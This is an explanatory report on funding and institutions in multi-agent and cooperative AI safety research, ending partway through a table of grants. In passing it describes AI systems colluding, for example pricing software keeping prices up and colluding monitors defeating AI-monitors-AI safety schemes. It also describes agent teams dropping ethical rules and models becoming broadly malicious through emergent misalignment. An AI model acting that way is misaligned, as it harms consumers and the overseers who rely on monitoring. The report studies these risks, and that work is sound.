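# Grants and institutional homes in multi-agent and cooperative AI safety research

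## What multi-agent safety research is and how it can be paid for

Multi-agent safety research is the study of harms that arise from interactions among several AI systems, including systems that are each safe alone. It overlaps with cooperative AI, research on making AI systems better at cooperating with each other and with people, and at helping people cooperate. Most work on AI safety has concerned single systems (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025, *Distributional AGI Safety*). Between 2023 and 2025, funders supported multi-agent work largely through grants for particular projects, many of them from one UK charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), and most of the researchers worked in university groups. Few organisations seem to have formed around the subject. People disagree about whether the field would have grown faster, and kept more of its people and tools, with organisations of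 its own.

### Why safe agents can do harm together

An AI agent acts on behalf of someone, its principal. In the narrow sense now common in the field, an agent is aligned if it acts according to its principal's values and preferences. This definition does not cover other principals, whose interests will usually partly agree and partly conflict with the first one's. Game theorists call such a situation a mixed-motive setting.

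*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a low-stakes example in which an assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Suppose two users have such assistants, A and B, and each assistant can book one table or book everywhere. The payoffs below are from the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), with the payoff to A's user first in each cell.

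| | B books one table | B books everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **A books one table** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **A books everywhere** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If B books one table, A's user gets 1.5 if A books everywhere and 1 if A also books one table. If B books everywhere, A's user gets 0 if A does the same and −0.5 if A books one table. Booking everywhere is better for A's user in both cases, so an assistant that serves its user faithfully will do it. B faces the same choice, so each user ends up with 0 when both could have had 1. Neither assistant has malfunctioned, and testing either one alone would show it to be loyal and competent.

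A change in the situation can make the better outcome achievable. If A can commit to booking one table on condition that B does too, B does best by agreeing. Repetition may also be enough. Suppose the assistants meet every evening, and each books one table until the other books everywhere, then books everywhere itself from the next evening on. Let δ be the weight that each puts on tomorrow's payoff relative to today's. Booking one table is then worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which is 1/(1 − δ), while booking everywhere is worth 1.5 tonight and nothing afterwards. Booking one table is at least as good whenever δ is at least 1/3. Much of cooperative AI consists of attempts to build commitments, reputations and rules of this sort into AI systems or around them.

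Building assistants that care about everybody may not solve the problem. An assistant that maximised the two users' total payoff would hold back here, whatever the other assistant did. But users may well prefer the assistant that gets them a table, and competition between developers would then favour the less considerate product. Even agents with a common goal might act in incompatible ways.

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks, some set in an AI consultancy and others in an AI software team. The teams met business goals better but followed the rules for their behaviour less closely. Transcripts suggested two reasons: agents working on a narrow part of the job dropped ethical constraints that applied to the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others.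 *Worse Together* (2026) reports that giving each user a separate agent can itself create coordination problems, for instance when several people's coding agents share a computing cluster.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that alignment does not carry over from individuals to groups, but acknowledges that none of the studies it reviews shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Flaws in the individual agents may therefore explain part of the results. The restaurant example avoids this problem because it assumes perfect loyalty, but it is a stylised game and cannot show how often such situations occur. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes several incidents from 2025 and 2026 in which many agents acted together outside the laboratory.

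### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by whether cooperation is desirable and by how far the agents' objectives agree.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same clear objective but cannot act together to achieve it. Agents have the same objective only if they win or lose together, so two agents competing for a single prize do not qualify. Hammond and colleagues illustrated miscoordination by training one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

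Conflict here has a broader meaning than in ordinary speech. It is any outcome in a mixed-motive setting from which someone could gain without anyone else losing, which economists describe as lying off the Pareto frontier. In the restaurant example, only the bottom-right cell qualifies. The two lopsided cells are unfair, but any move away from them would leave someone worse off. Wars, lawsuits and the exhaustion of a fishery all count as conflict under this definition. In GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models share fish, pasture or the right to pollute, even the most advanced of 15 models kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time.

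Collusion is unwanted cooperation between AI systems. The standard example comes from markets. After German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software in 2017, margins rose by 28% where two stations competed, which strongly suggests that the programs had learned to keep prices up. Collusion also matters for safety methods that use one AI system to monitor another, which fail if the two collude.

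Seven risk factors can lead to these failures: information asymmetries, network effects (small changes in the connections between agents that alter how the whole network behaves), selection pressures, destabilising dynamics such as feedback loops, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that a group has but none of its members do), and multi-agent security.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, which stem from the agents' incentives and may get worse as the agents become more capable. If they are right, part of the field will need attention for a long time, which is a reason to consider continuity of support.

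### How the field began

Computer scientists have simulated interacting agents since the 1970s, and by the 1990s they were designing systems for auctions and negotiation. Later work in machine learning focused more on games that one side wins and the other loses. Dafoe and colleagues roughly classified papers by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" and counted citations. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, around 10–15% of citations to multi-agent papers went to work on purely conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. Pure conflict is rare in life, so the count suggested a gap in machine learning research on other kinds of interaction.

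To fill this gap, they proposed a field called Cooperative AI in a paper for a workshop at the 2020 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. It would study how people and machines can improve their joint welfare. They distinguished alignment, a "vertical" problem between a principal and an agent, from the "horizontal" problems of Cooperative AI, which arise among several principals whose preferences all count. They described the field as a bet that certain conversations across disciplines would be productive and were not otherwise happening.

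The field also has a second origin, outside the universities. In December 2019 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, began to post Jesse Clifton's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Clifton was concerned with threats and destructive conflict between powerful AI systems, or between people who use them, and with the commitments and bargaining methods that might prevent them. The Center hoped that academics, grant recipients and full-time researchers on its own staff would take up these questions. Grants and jobs were therefore both options from the start, although nobody then presented them as alternatives.

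The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) followed in 2021. According to an early page on its website, it was announced on 4 May in a *Nature* commentary by Dafoe and five co-authors, with a first commitment of USD 15 million from one donor. Its charitable purposes include research on "cooperative intelligence" and protecting the public through safe uses of AI, according to the Charity Commission's *Governing document COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*. CAIF's website lists both Dafoe and Clifton as trustees, so both roots are represented on its board.

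Cooperative AI and multi-agent safety overlap but have never been quite the same field. A tool that helps human negotiators reach agreement belongs only to cooperative AI. Research on malicious instructions that spread from one agent to another belongs to multi-agent safety, as does most work on collusion, which aims to stop agents from cooperating. Any figure for the money or people in "the field" depends on which of the two it covers.

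### What each kind of funding pays for

A project grant pays for a stated piece of research over a fixed period, usually one to three years. Funding ends on the agreed date even if the software is unfinished or the postdoc has not found another job. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* call covered research staff, materials (including software and computing), travel and publication. It excluded teaching salaries and capped indirect costs, such as offices and accounting, at 10%. Caltech's notice of the call to its own applicants, *Cooperative AI Research Grants 2025*, gives a maximum length of two years and lists a separate track for early-career researchers, with up to GBP 100,000 over up to 12 months. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* for multi-agent security has similar terms, with typical grants of USD 10,000 to over USD 300,000 and overheads of up to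 10%.

Funders still rely on this form of funding. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, from 2026, offers up to USD 300,000 in one tier and up to USD 1 million in another. The larger sum could pay a small team for a while.

Because overheads are capped at 10%, a grant holder needs a host that already has a building and a payroll. Caltech sets its own minimum overhead rate and tells applicants to account for the required amount with their division. If that minimum exceeds 10%, someone has to cover the difference. These terms suit a professor much better than a new organisation with no other income.

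Core funding is money that an organisation can spend on its general work, including permanent staff. It can pay an engineer to maintain a shared tool between projects, or a director to look for the next project. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, listed both general support for existing organisations and research projects in its call for work on AI governance. Initial grants typically ran for one to two years. Core funding can therefore run out as quickly as a project grant, but until it does, the organisation can decide which people and lines of work to keep.

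A fellowship pays for an individual researcher. The Cooperative AI Foundation's PhD fellowship, described in *Apply to the Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship by November 16th* (2025), gives current and future doctoral students extra financial and academic support. This kind of support ends when the award or the degree does, and the trained researcher may or may not find a post that lets them continue working on the subject.

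A seed grant pays to set up a laboratory, which other money is then expected to sustain. The Cooperative AI Foundation's list of grants includes USD 500,000 over 2021–2025 for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University, under Vincent Conitzer. Like a project grant, a seed grant has an end date, but if it succeeds, the laboratory continues afterwards. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research offered similar "academic start-up packages", along with support for existing nonprofits and money to start new organisations. Funders therefore had ways to pay for institutions, but it is unclear whether enough people had credible plans for them.

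### The claim in five premises

An institutional home is, roughly, a body that employs researchers beyond a single grant, sets its own agenda on the subject and can outlast its founders. The claim that grants without such homes held multi-agent safety back needs all of the following to be true:

1. Support for the field came mainly as grants from CAIF.
2. Few organisations dedicated to the subject existed, and few were founded.
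3. The field grew less than it could have.
4. Work lapsed when grants ended.
5. Organisations would have done better at a similar cost.

The premises about CAIF and the number of organisations only describe how the field is arranged, and both could be true of a healthy field. Both also depend on definitions, since a university laboratory with a permanent professor might count as an institutional home.

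Slow growth in people, projects and results is harder to establish because it requires some idea of how much growth was possible. If few researchers wanted to work on the subject, or few submitted proposals worth funding, a lack of organisations may not have been what slowed it. The premise about lapsed work concerns continuity, meaning whether people, tools and lines of research remain after the grant that started them ends. A project that stops because it answered its question is no loss, and another group can continue a line of research without an institution to support the transfer.

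The comparison with organisations probably matters most, and it is the hardest to test because most of those organisations were never founded. The phrase "at a similar cost" also matters a good deal. A grant with a 10% cap on overheads looks cheap partly because a university pays the rest, whereas an independent organisation has to pay for its own premises.

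## What counts as an institutional home, and which ones the field had

Some people would count a professor with a few doctoral students, a charity that has changed its focus, or a team inside a technology company as an institutional home, while others would count none of them. Four tests help settle the disagreement.

A body passes the staffing test if it employs at least one researcher on the subject whose job does not end with a particular grant. A professor counts, but a postdoctoral researcher on a two-year project does not. To pass the agenda test, the body must choose its own research questions, and multi-agent risk must be one of its main subjects. A computer science department has plenty of permanent staff but fails this test. The funding test requires some core funding. A body passes the survival test if the posts, the money and the agenda would remain after its leader left. The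 best evidence for this is what happened after a past leader left, and if none has left, any verdict is a prediction.

An institution can pass most of these tests and still be a poor home for the subject. A permanent contract protects a researcher's job but leaves them free to work on something else, and the institution's leaders can change its agenda.

The tests can fairly be criticized on staffing for suiting independent charities better than universities. A tenured professor can expect to work for decades, while the Center on Long-Term Risk, an independent institute in London, aims to hold enough money for 12 months. The criticism is weaker on survival, because a university that loses a professor may well appoint somebody in a different field.

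### Two university laboratories

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) helped to set up the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University with a seed grant of USD 500,000, but most of the lab's known funding came from elsewhere. CAIF mentions on its *Announcements* page a further USD 3 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, and Carnegie Mellon also reports a gift of that size. CAIF's grant was therefore one seventh of the combined sum.

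FOCAL passes the staffing test because of its director, Vincent Conitzer, who left a named chair at Duke University for Carnegie Mellon. He is a professor of computer science there, according to the university's staff profile, *Vincent Conitzer*, and also holds a post at Oxford. The other researchers' positions are less secure. When CAIF announced the grant, the laboratory was looking for postdoctoral fellows, whose jobs are normally temporary, and doctoral students, who would enter through the university's ordinary computer science programme. If the outside money stopped, Conitzer would still have a job, but the laboratory might have no other researchers.

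The laboratory also has its own agenda, which is to develop game theory for advanced AI agents, with a focus on how they can cooperate. On the Future of Life Institute's *Vincent Conitzer* page, Conitzer warns that AI systems which stubbornly pursue their own objectives may reach outcomes far worse for everyone than cooperation. He adds that designers can make AI agents fundamentally unlike human players, and that researchers often overlook this approach. For instance, two programs could read each other's code before they act. In the restaurant example, this would let each assistant check that the other will book only one table if it does the same.

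Funding is harder to judge. Gifts to universities often leave the recipient considerable freedom, and if this one did, FOCAL effectively had core funding. The amount was substantial for the field. If the laboratory had spent both sums evenly over the five calendar years from 2021 to 2025, it would have had USD 700,000 a year, more than CAIF paid its own staff in 2024. But a gift runs out, and it does not commit the university to anything afterwards.

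FOCAL probably fails the survival test. It is named after a subject, and a successor could take over its workshops, online seminars and visitor programme. But Conitzer's main appointment is in the computer science department, which has many subjects to cover. If he left, the department would have no obvious duty to hire another specialist in cooperation between AI systems.

The Foerster Lab for AI Research (FLAIR) at Oxford is a different case, because the university was already paying to create it when CAIF's money arrived. Jakob Foerster joined the department of engineering science in autumn 2021, according to the University of Oxford's *Jakob Foerster* profile. CAIF first announced USD 200,000 to support Christian Schroeder de Witt's work in the new group, and its list of grants gives the figure as GBP 166,370 for 2021–2023. Schroeder de Witt became the group's first postdoctoral researcher,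 which in CAIF's view helped the laboratory grow faster.

Foerster, an associate professor, passes the staffing test, but Schroeder de Witt's original post does not, since it depended on a grant with an end date. It is also somewhat unclear how much time Foerster gives the laboratory. He writes in an undated note on his website that he divides his time equally between FLAIR and FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory.

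FLAIR does not work only on multi-agent risk either. CAIF describes FLAIR's subject as machine learning in settings where agents must account for, and perhaps influence, what other agents are learning. Such research can help agents avoid destructive conflict, but it can also make them more capable, for example at getting their own way. Foerster's list of research interests ranges from AI and science to "anything but supervised learning that is well motivated". Multi-agent learning is one of the laboratory's main subjects, but the harms it may cause are a smaller part of the agenda, so FLAIR only partly passes this test.

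The laboratory has several sources of funding. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Jakob Foerster* profile lists a 2023 starter grant from the European Research Council, an award from JPMorgan for work on AI in finance and one from Amazon for work on large language models. Losing CAIF's support could therefore not by itself have closed the laboratory. But these awards are not core funding, and a group that depends on them will tend to follow its funders' interests. The laboratory also probably fails the survival test, since it carries its founder's name and would be unlikely to continue at Oxford without him.

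The Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague, founded in 2022, meets the agenda test better than FLAIR does. Jan Kulveit and his colleagues study how systems of many interacting people and AI agents behave, and how to align such systems. Like FOCAL, the group belongs to a university that could in principle keep it going, but whether it passes the other tests depends on how it pays its researchers and whether Charles University would maintain it without Kulveit. It is at least a partial home, and an example of a university group in the field outside Britain and America.

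### An institute that outlived its parent

The Center on Long-Term Risk is the best example of an independent institute with a long interest in conflict between AI systems. Volunteers started it in July 2013 and spent nothing in their first year, according to its *Transparency* page. In 2014 it spent USD 28,422. For most of its history it was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity, until a new British charity took over the work at the end of 2021. The Swiss foundation has since ceased operations, but the Center has continued.

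The figures below come from the charity's accounts and the Charity Commission's *Financial history CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK*, and the percentages are calculated from them. Related parties are people and organisations with close ties to the charity.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average staff, adjusted for part-time work | 9 | 12.7 | 17 |
| Staff costs | £0.88m | £0.94m | £0.86m |
| Rent and maintenance | £0.24m | £0.44m | £0.60m |
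| Total spending | £1.72m | £2.01m | £2.36m |
| Total income | £3.38m | £3.04m | £2.31m |
| Share of income from related parties | 81% | 54% | 20% |

The Center on Long-term Risk's staff almost doubled in two years, but its research probably grew less. Average headcount rose by a third in 2024 while staff costs fell, so the cost per person dropped from about £74,000 to £50,000. The number of employees earning at least £60,000 also fell, from nine to five. Some of the extra staff may have been junior or short-term, and the center's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024) mentions temporary contracts that ended during the year. Still, the center employed researchers whose jobs did not depend on a single project, which is enough to meet the staffing test.

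The charity's spending in 2024 is an equally poor guide to its research that year. It gave up its old office at the end of the year. Rent, maintenance, a provision for repairs and the written-off value of the building work and furniture together came to almost £1 million, more than it spent on staff. Part of this was a one-off cost of leaving, and the charity's remaining lease commitments fell from £417,000 to £58,000.

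The institute does well on core funding. About 94% of its income in 2024 came without restrictions on how it could be spent, and its trustees reported enough reserves for more than 12 months of planned spending. It also became less dependent on related parties, which had supplied more than half of its income in 2023, according to the Center on Long-term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* for that year. Its funding was still uncertain, however. It planned a much smaller budget for 2023 than for 2022 because of a funding shortfall, although its income for 2023 turned out to be £3.04 million, before falling by almost a quarter in 2024.

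The Center on Long-Term Risk's leadership changed twice within a year. Jesse Clifton, whose research agenda had helped to found the field, stepped down as executive director around the beginning of 2025 and became an advisor. Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor succeeded him as managing director and research director. Taylor left in August, after which Cook stayed on and Niels Warncke led the empirical research, according to the center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*. The center still ran its summer fellowship for a fifth time and hired one of the fellows, but its work to bring new people into the field suffered, which it blamed on staff departures.

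The institute is hardest to classify by its research agenda. In both 2023 and 2024, it devoted most of its research to preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems. One topic was the commitment race, in which each side hurries to bind itself to a demand before the other does, and both may end up bound to incompatible demands. Another was the surrogate goal, which a designer could give to an AI system that negotiates for someone and expects threats. The designer would make the system care about some harmless thing as much as about its principal's real interests, in the hope that an opponent would threaten the harmless thing instead. If the opponent then carried out the threat, nobody would lose anything that matters.

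Surrogate goals are one attempt at a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as it would otherwise have been. Researchers at the institute have studied when AI systems would choose such methods on their own and when they would need encouragement. These are strictly multi-agent problems, because they don't arise with only one agent.

The Center on Long-Term Risk changed its emphasis in 2025. Its *2025 Plans* gave most of the research effort to experiments with language models that outsiders could easily understand and assess. The aim was to build a reputation and working relationships with AI companies, government institutes and other safety researchers. The experiments mainly concerned the "personas" that models adopt. Staff helped to discover emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes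 malicious much more widely. They also led work on inoculation prompting, which explicitly asks for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks.

This research was influential, and OpenAI and Anthropic published follow-up work. But a malicious persona is a fault in a single model, and researchers can study it without a second agent. The connection to multi-agent safety is spite, the willingness to accept a loss in order to harm others, which would make conflict between AI systems more likely and more destructive. The institute investigated whether training a model on zero-sum games makes it spiteful. Although it had ample core funding, it paid for this work, some of its most clearly multi-agent research, partly with grants from CAIF and the Foresight Institute.

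It kept working on the subject, with safe Pareto improvements as one of its two main agendas, and in 2025 it began drafting policies on them for AI companies to adopt. It still describes its research as mostly about conflict and cooperation between powerful AI systems. The institute therefore passes the staffing, funding and survival tests, and passes the agenda test with a qualification, because the share of its work on multi-agent risk has probably fallen.

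The new leaders may not have caused the shift. The trustees said they had appointed insiders because insiders knew the institute well enough to handle "new strategic directions", which suggests that the trustees already expected the direction to change. A university group with a stable leader can also change its subject, but a professor who changes topic usually takes a few students along, while an institute can redirect most of its staff in a single planning round.

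### A funder that also employs researchers

CAIF employs staff as well as making grants. It had an average of six employees in 2024 and five in 2023, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024*. Its staff costs more than doubled over the same period, from £165,000 to £382,000. Before that it was barely an employer, with total spending of only £91,510 in the accounts to the end of 2022, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*.

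Few of CAIF's six staff were full-time researchers. The accounts and CAIF's grants page together mention a research director, a managing director, an associate director for research and grants, and staff responsible for operations, for grants and events, and for policy and partnerships. Only two of these titles include the word "research", and one of those jobs also involves handling grants. CAIF planned to hire two research analysts in 2025, which would have roughly doubled its research staff. CAIF passes the staffing test because it has a research director, Lewis Hammond, but in 2024 it was still much smaller as a research group than the Center on Long-Term Risk or many university laboratories.

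CAIF's output was nevertheless important. Most of the work on *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the report that gave the field its division into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, took place in 2024. That year CAIF submitted a shortened draft to the European Union's consultation on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. CAIF says that later versions of the code's list of risks included most of its proposed additions on multi-agent risk. It also ran a contest at the NeurIPS conference and wrote an online course. A university group could have written the report, but it would have had less reason to spend months on a government consultation, which does little for an academic career.

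CAIF passes the agenda test more easily than any other body considered so far, because cooperation involving AI systems is written into its charitable purposes. This gives the subject protection it lacks when it depends on a professor's current interests. But the purposes are broader than multi-agent risk. CAIF could move towards tools for democratic deliberation, for example, without breaking its own rules, and its plans for 2025 included exploring what it might contribute there.

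It also has core funding. All of its 2024 income was unrestricted, and it ended the year with £2.7 million in reserves, far above its minimum of about £150,000. The weakness is that nearly all of that income came from one donor, Macroscopic Ventures, as part of a four-year commitment.

Macroscopic Ventures also supports the Center on Long-Term Risk. The Center and CAIF share people as well. Ruairi Donnelly chaired the Center's board until July 2023 and was a trustee of CAIF until June 2025, when Clifton joined CAIF's board. Counting the two as separate homes therefore slightly overstates their independence. Both would be in difficulty if Macroscopic Ventures lost its money or its interest in the subject, whereas a bad year for Carnegie Mellon would hardly affect Oxford.

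Board turnover in 2025 partly tested whether CAIF could survive changes in leadership. Allan Dafoe, who had done as much as anyone to start the field, stepped down as chair in May, and Gillian Hadfield replaced him. Dario Amodei and Donnelly left the board the same year. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because trustees are volunteers who leave the daily work to staff. Hammond's departure would be a harder test, at least until CAIF has several researchers who could replace him.

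### Teams inside companies

Google DeepMind should come near the top of any list of places where people have had steady jobs in this field. It has had researchers working on multi-agent questions since before CAIF existed. They built Melting Pot, a set of simulated worlds for testing whether AI agents can cooperate with unfamiliar partners, and later Concordia, in which language models play characters in a story. CAIF based its 2023 and 2024 contests on these tools. Tomašev and colleagues wrote *Distributional AGI Safety* at Google DeepMind, and Dafoe worked there while he chaired CAIF.

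It passes the staffing test, since the company pays these researchers salaries and they do not have to win grants. It also passes the funding test, as long as its parent company wants to pay for the work. That dependence makes the agenda test harder to pass. Research managers may give a team a lot of freedom, but the company ultimately decides which subjects get people and computing power. A team could lose either to a product launch, however good its research was. Outsiders also can't easily tell how large the team is, because a paper lists its contributors but not how they divide their time.

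Survival also means something different in a company. Google DeepMind has enough specialists to continue its multi-agent work if any one researcher left, but a change of priorities might end that work suddenly. Whether the company meets the survival criterion depends on which risk seems greater, and for a commercial laboratory in a fast-moving industry, that is probably a change of priorities.

Another limitation, which the four tests do not capture, is that a home inside a company may do little for people who work elsewhere. The company that made Melting Pot let outsiders use it, but running it took a lot of computing power. Akbir Khan, at University College London, used a GBP 10,000 grant from CAIF to study how agents can influence each other's learning. Related work outside the company rebuilt some of the Melting Pot scenarios to need less computing power, so that more academics could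 use them.

Some of the field's most productive researchers had permanent jobs on these teams throughout the period, which seriously weakens the claim that the field had only short grants to rely on. The claim could still be true of everyone else, but it would then be about a lack of independent homes, which are free to criticise AI companies and to publish whatever they find.

### How many organisations were new

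All of the bodies above, apart from the company teams, began work between 2013 and 2022. This report counts an organisation as a new one for multi-agent safety if it began between 2023 and 2025, can hire people in its own name, employs researchers, and has had harms from interactions among AI systems as its main subject from the start. It excludes university laboratories and company teams because including them would mean also including every new academic group in any field used for comparison, and nobody keeps a list of those.

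Softmax is the most promising candidate. Emmett Shear, who was briefly chief executive of OpenAI in 2023, launched the company with colleagues in 2025 to study what they call organic alignment, in which separate agents can come to act as parts of a larger whole, much as cells do in a body. The company trains many agents together in simulated worlds to learn how this happens. Interaction between agents is clearly its main subject, so it belongs to cooperative AI without much doubt. It fits multi-agent safety only on a generous reading, because it treats interaction mostly as a way to produce well-behaved agents and less as a source of harm.

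The Institute for Decentralized AI is a weaker candidate. It received a grant for a project on overseeing networks of many agents from the AI Safety Fund, which leading AI companies and several philanthropists set up in 2023. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes the institute as part of the Cosmos Institute, so it may not be a separate organisation. Its name also suggests a wider interest in who controls AI. It could become a home for multi-agent safety if overseeing agent networks became its main work, but one project is not enough to show that this has happened.

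The Oxford Witt Lab is excluded only because it is part of a university. Schroeder de Witt, FLAIR's first postdoctoral researcher, leads it and works on multi-agent security. An unofficial copy of its website lists a five-year national fellowship worth about £2.26 million. The fellowship is much longer than most grants in this field, and its value is more than CAIF spent in all of 2024. If university laboratories counted, this lab would be among the strongest candidates. A rule about legal form may miss what matters most to a researcher, which is several years of secure funding and the freedom to choose the questions.

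Among these candidates, only Softmax might count as an organisation founded for multi-agent safety. It is safer to say that very few people founded one than that nobody did, but even that is uncertain. A thorough search might find several more, because small charities and companies are easy to miss and public registers do not sort them by research subject.

A useful comparison is with evaluation, which tests what AI systems can and will do, and interpretability, which tries to explain how they work inside. Under the same rule, at least four organisations in these two fields began in 2023 or 2024. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, started in 2023, and METR, which measures how well they carry out long tasks, became independent that year. Goodfire and Transluce, which both have tools for examining the inside of models, followed in 2024. This count excludes the government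 institutes that Britain and America set up in the same period.

Four homes against one or zero is a clear difference, but well-known organisations such as Apollo Research and METR are easier to count. A fair count in 2028 might also look different, because a team inside another organisation can later become a home, as METR did when it became independent. The AI Safety Fund's announcement is consistent with the count. Two of its 11 new grants were for work on multi-agent systems and went to the University of Toronto and the Institute for Decentralized AI, while Apollo Research received one in its own name for detecting scheming by AI agents. However, the fund had asked for proposals on agent evaluation, among other topics, so its list was bound to favour evaluators.

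Evaluation organisations could also earn money outside grants, because AI companies and governments want somebody to test new models before release and some are willing to pay for it. In 2023 hardly anyone was buying tests of how thousands of agents from different companies would behave together. A shortage of new multi-agent organisations may therefore reflect a lack of customers as much as funders' choices.

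## The Cooperative AI Foundation's money and grants, 2021 to 2025

CAIF publishes a list of its grants and, as a British charity, has to file accounts. Both need careful reading. CAIF's support for research probably more than doubled in 2024, although a quick look at the accounts suggests that it fell sharply.

### One donor with three names

CAIF has had the same main donor throughout, which has changed its name twice. In 2021 the donor was called the Center on Emerging Risk Research, and it committed USD 15 million to CAIF. It described itself on an early CAIF website as a Swiss nonprofit that supported research on how to improve the lives of future generations. It then became Polaris Ventures, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's entry on CAIF, and is now Macroscopic Ventures, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry.

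FOCAL received a USD 3 million gift from the Center on Emerging Risk Research and a much smaller seed grant from CAIF, and both came from the same donor. The USD 3 million gift was almost as large as the 17 grants in CAIF's published lists combined, so counting only CAIF's grants misses a good part of what CAIF's donor spent on the field.

It is less clear how the original pledge relates to the sums in the accounts. In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation received USD 3.0 million as part of a four-year commitment of USD 11.4 million from Macroscopic Ventures. The foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* instead lists a four-year commitment of £8.95 million from Polaris Ventures. These are almost certainly the same commitment, since £8.95 million is USD 11.4 million at 1.27 dollars to the pound, roughly the exchange rate at the end of 2023.

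CAIF does not explain in either set of accounts how the four-year sum of USD 11.4 million fits with the USD 15 million, but the smaller sum is probably part of the larger one. In its 2026 job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer*, CAIF still described itself as backed by a USD 15 million commitment. If the four-year sum had been extra, the total would have been USD 26.4 million, and CAIF would have had good reason to mention that when recruiting a new leader. The donor may have paid the other USD 3.6 million before the four years began, or kept it for later. CAIF wanted its new chief executive to build a "diversified funding base", so it evidently did not plan to rely on one donor indefinitely.

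### Income, spending and reserves

The figures below come from CAIF's accounts for 2023 and 2024, and the totals match the Charity Commission's *Financial history* of the charity. Staff, events and grants add up to less than total spending because the table leaves out smaller costs.

| | July–December 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £2.42m | £1.97m | £2.37m |
| Total spending | £0.09m | £2.35m | £1.73m |
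| Spending on grants | £0.01m | £1.81m | £1.03m |
| Spending on staff | £0.04m | £0.17m | £0.38m |
| Spending on events | under £0.01m | £0.15m | £0.25m |
| Reserves at end of period | £2.46m | £2.08m | £2.72m |
| Cash at end of period | £0.20m | £3.61m | £3.96m |

The 2022 column covers only six months, and most of the income in it had not yet arrived, because CAIF counts a donation once it is entitled to the money and likely to get it. On 31 December 2022, it had about £200,000 in the bank and was waiting for another £2.26 million. It became a company on 30 June 2021, according to a company-data site's entry for the Cooperative AI Foundation, but registered as a charity only on 12 December 2022, according to the Charity Commission's *Governance* page. CAIF therefore had a large pledge for about a year and a half before it was fully set up to spend it.

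CAIF's cash has exceeded its reserves since 2023 because it promises grants before it pays them. At the end of 2024 it owed £1.29 million, probably mostly to grant recipients. Its reserves, meaning its cash and other assets minus its debts, were £2.72 million, enough for about 19 months of spending at the 2024 rate.

Over these two and a half years CAIF took in £6.76 million and spent £4.17 million. In 2023 it committed roughly USD 2.3 million in new grants, exceeding its target of USD 1.18 million. For 2024 it planned up to £1.57 million of new research funding if it received enough good proposals, and its grants came to £1.03 million. CAIF could have afforded the full amount, since it started that year with £2 million in reserves and had more money on the way.

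Grants fell from 77% of spending in 2023 to 59% in 2024, while staff and events both grew. Events also support the field, though lists of research grants don't include them. In 2024 they included a four-day summer school for 46 people, mostly students at or near the start of a doctorate, and a retreat for 38 senior researchers. Most respondents to a survey after the retreat said it had led to new projects or collaborations.

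CAIF's reported support costs, which include accounting, insurance and travel, also fell, from £178,909 in 2023 to £19,806 in 2024. Most of the drop came from exchange rates, because the donor commits dollars and CAIF keeps its accounts in pounds. An exchange loss of £75,637 in 2023 was followed by a gain of £38,918 in 2024. Lower legal and professional fees account for most of the rest. The 2024 figure is therefore a poor guide to what a foundation of this kind costs to run.

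### The published grants

By the end of 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation had published summaries of 12 grants. It added five more in July 2025 (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025). The table lists them by starting year.

| Recipient | Subject | Sum | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conitzer, Carnegie Mellon (FOCAL) | Setting up a laboratory | USD 500,000 | 2021–2025 |
| Foerster and Schroeder de Witt, Oxford (FLAIR) | First postdoctoral post in a new laboratory | GBP 166,370 | 2021–2023 |
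| Khan, University College London | How agents influence each other's learning | GBP 10,000 | 2023 |
| Hadfield-Menell, MIT | A contest for cooperative agents | USD 134,175 | 2023–2024 |
| Halpern, Cornell | What it means for agents to share an intention | USD 123,682 | 2023–2025 |
| Barfuss, Bonn | When learning agents cooperate without being designed to | EUR 172,000 | 2023–2025 |
| Jaques, Washington, and Levine, Berkeley | Cooperation and negotiation in language models | USD 450,000 | 2023–2025 |
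| Gerstgrasser and Parkes, Harvard | How one agent's commitments can make others cooperate | USD 140,000 | 2024 |
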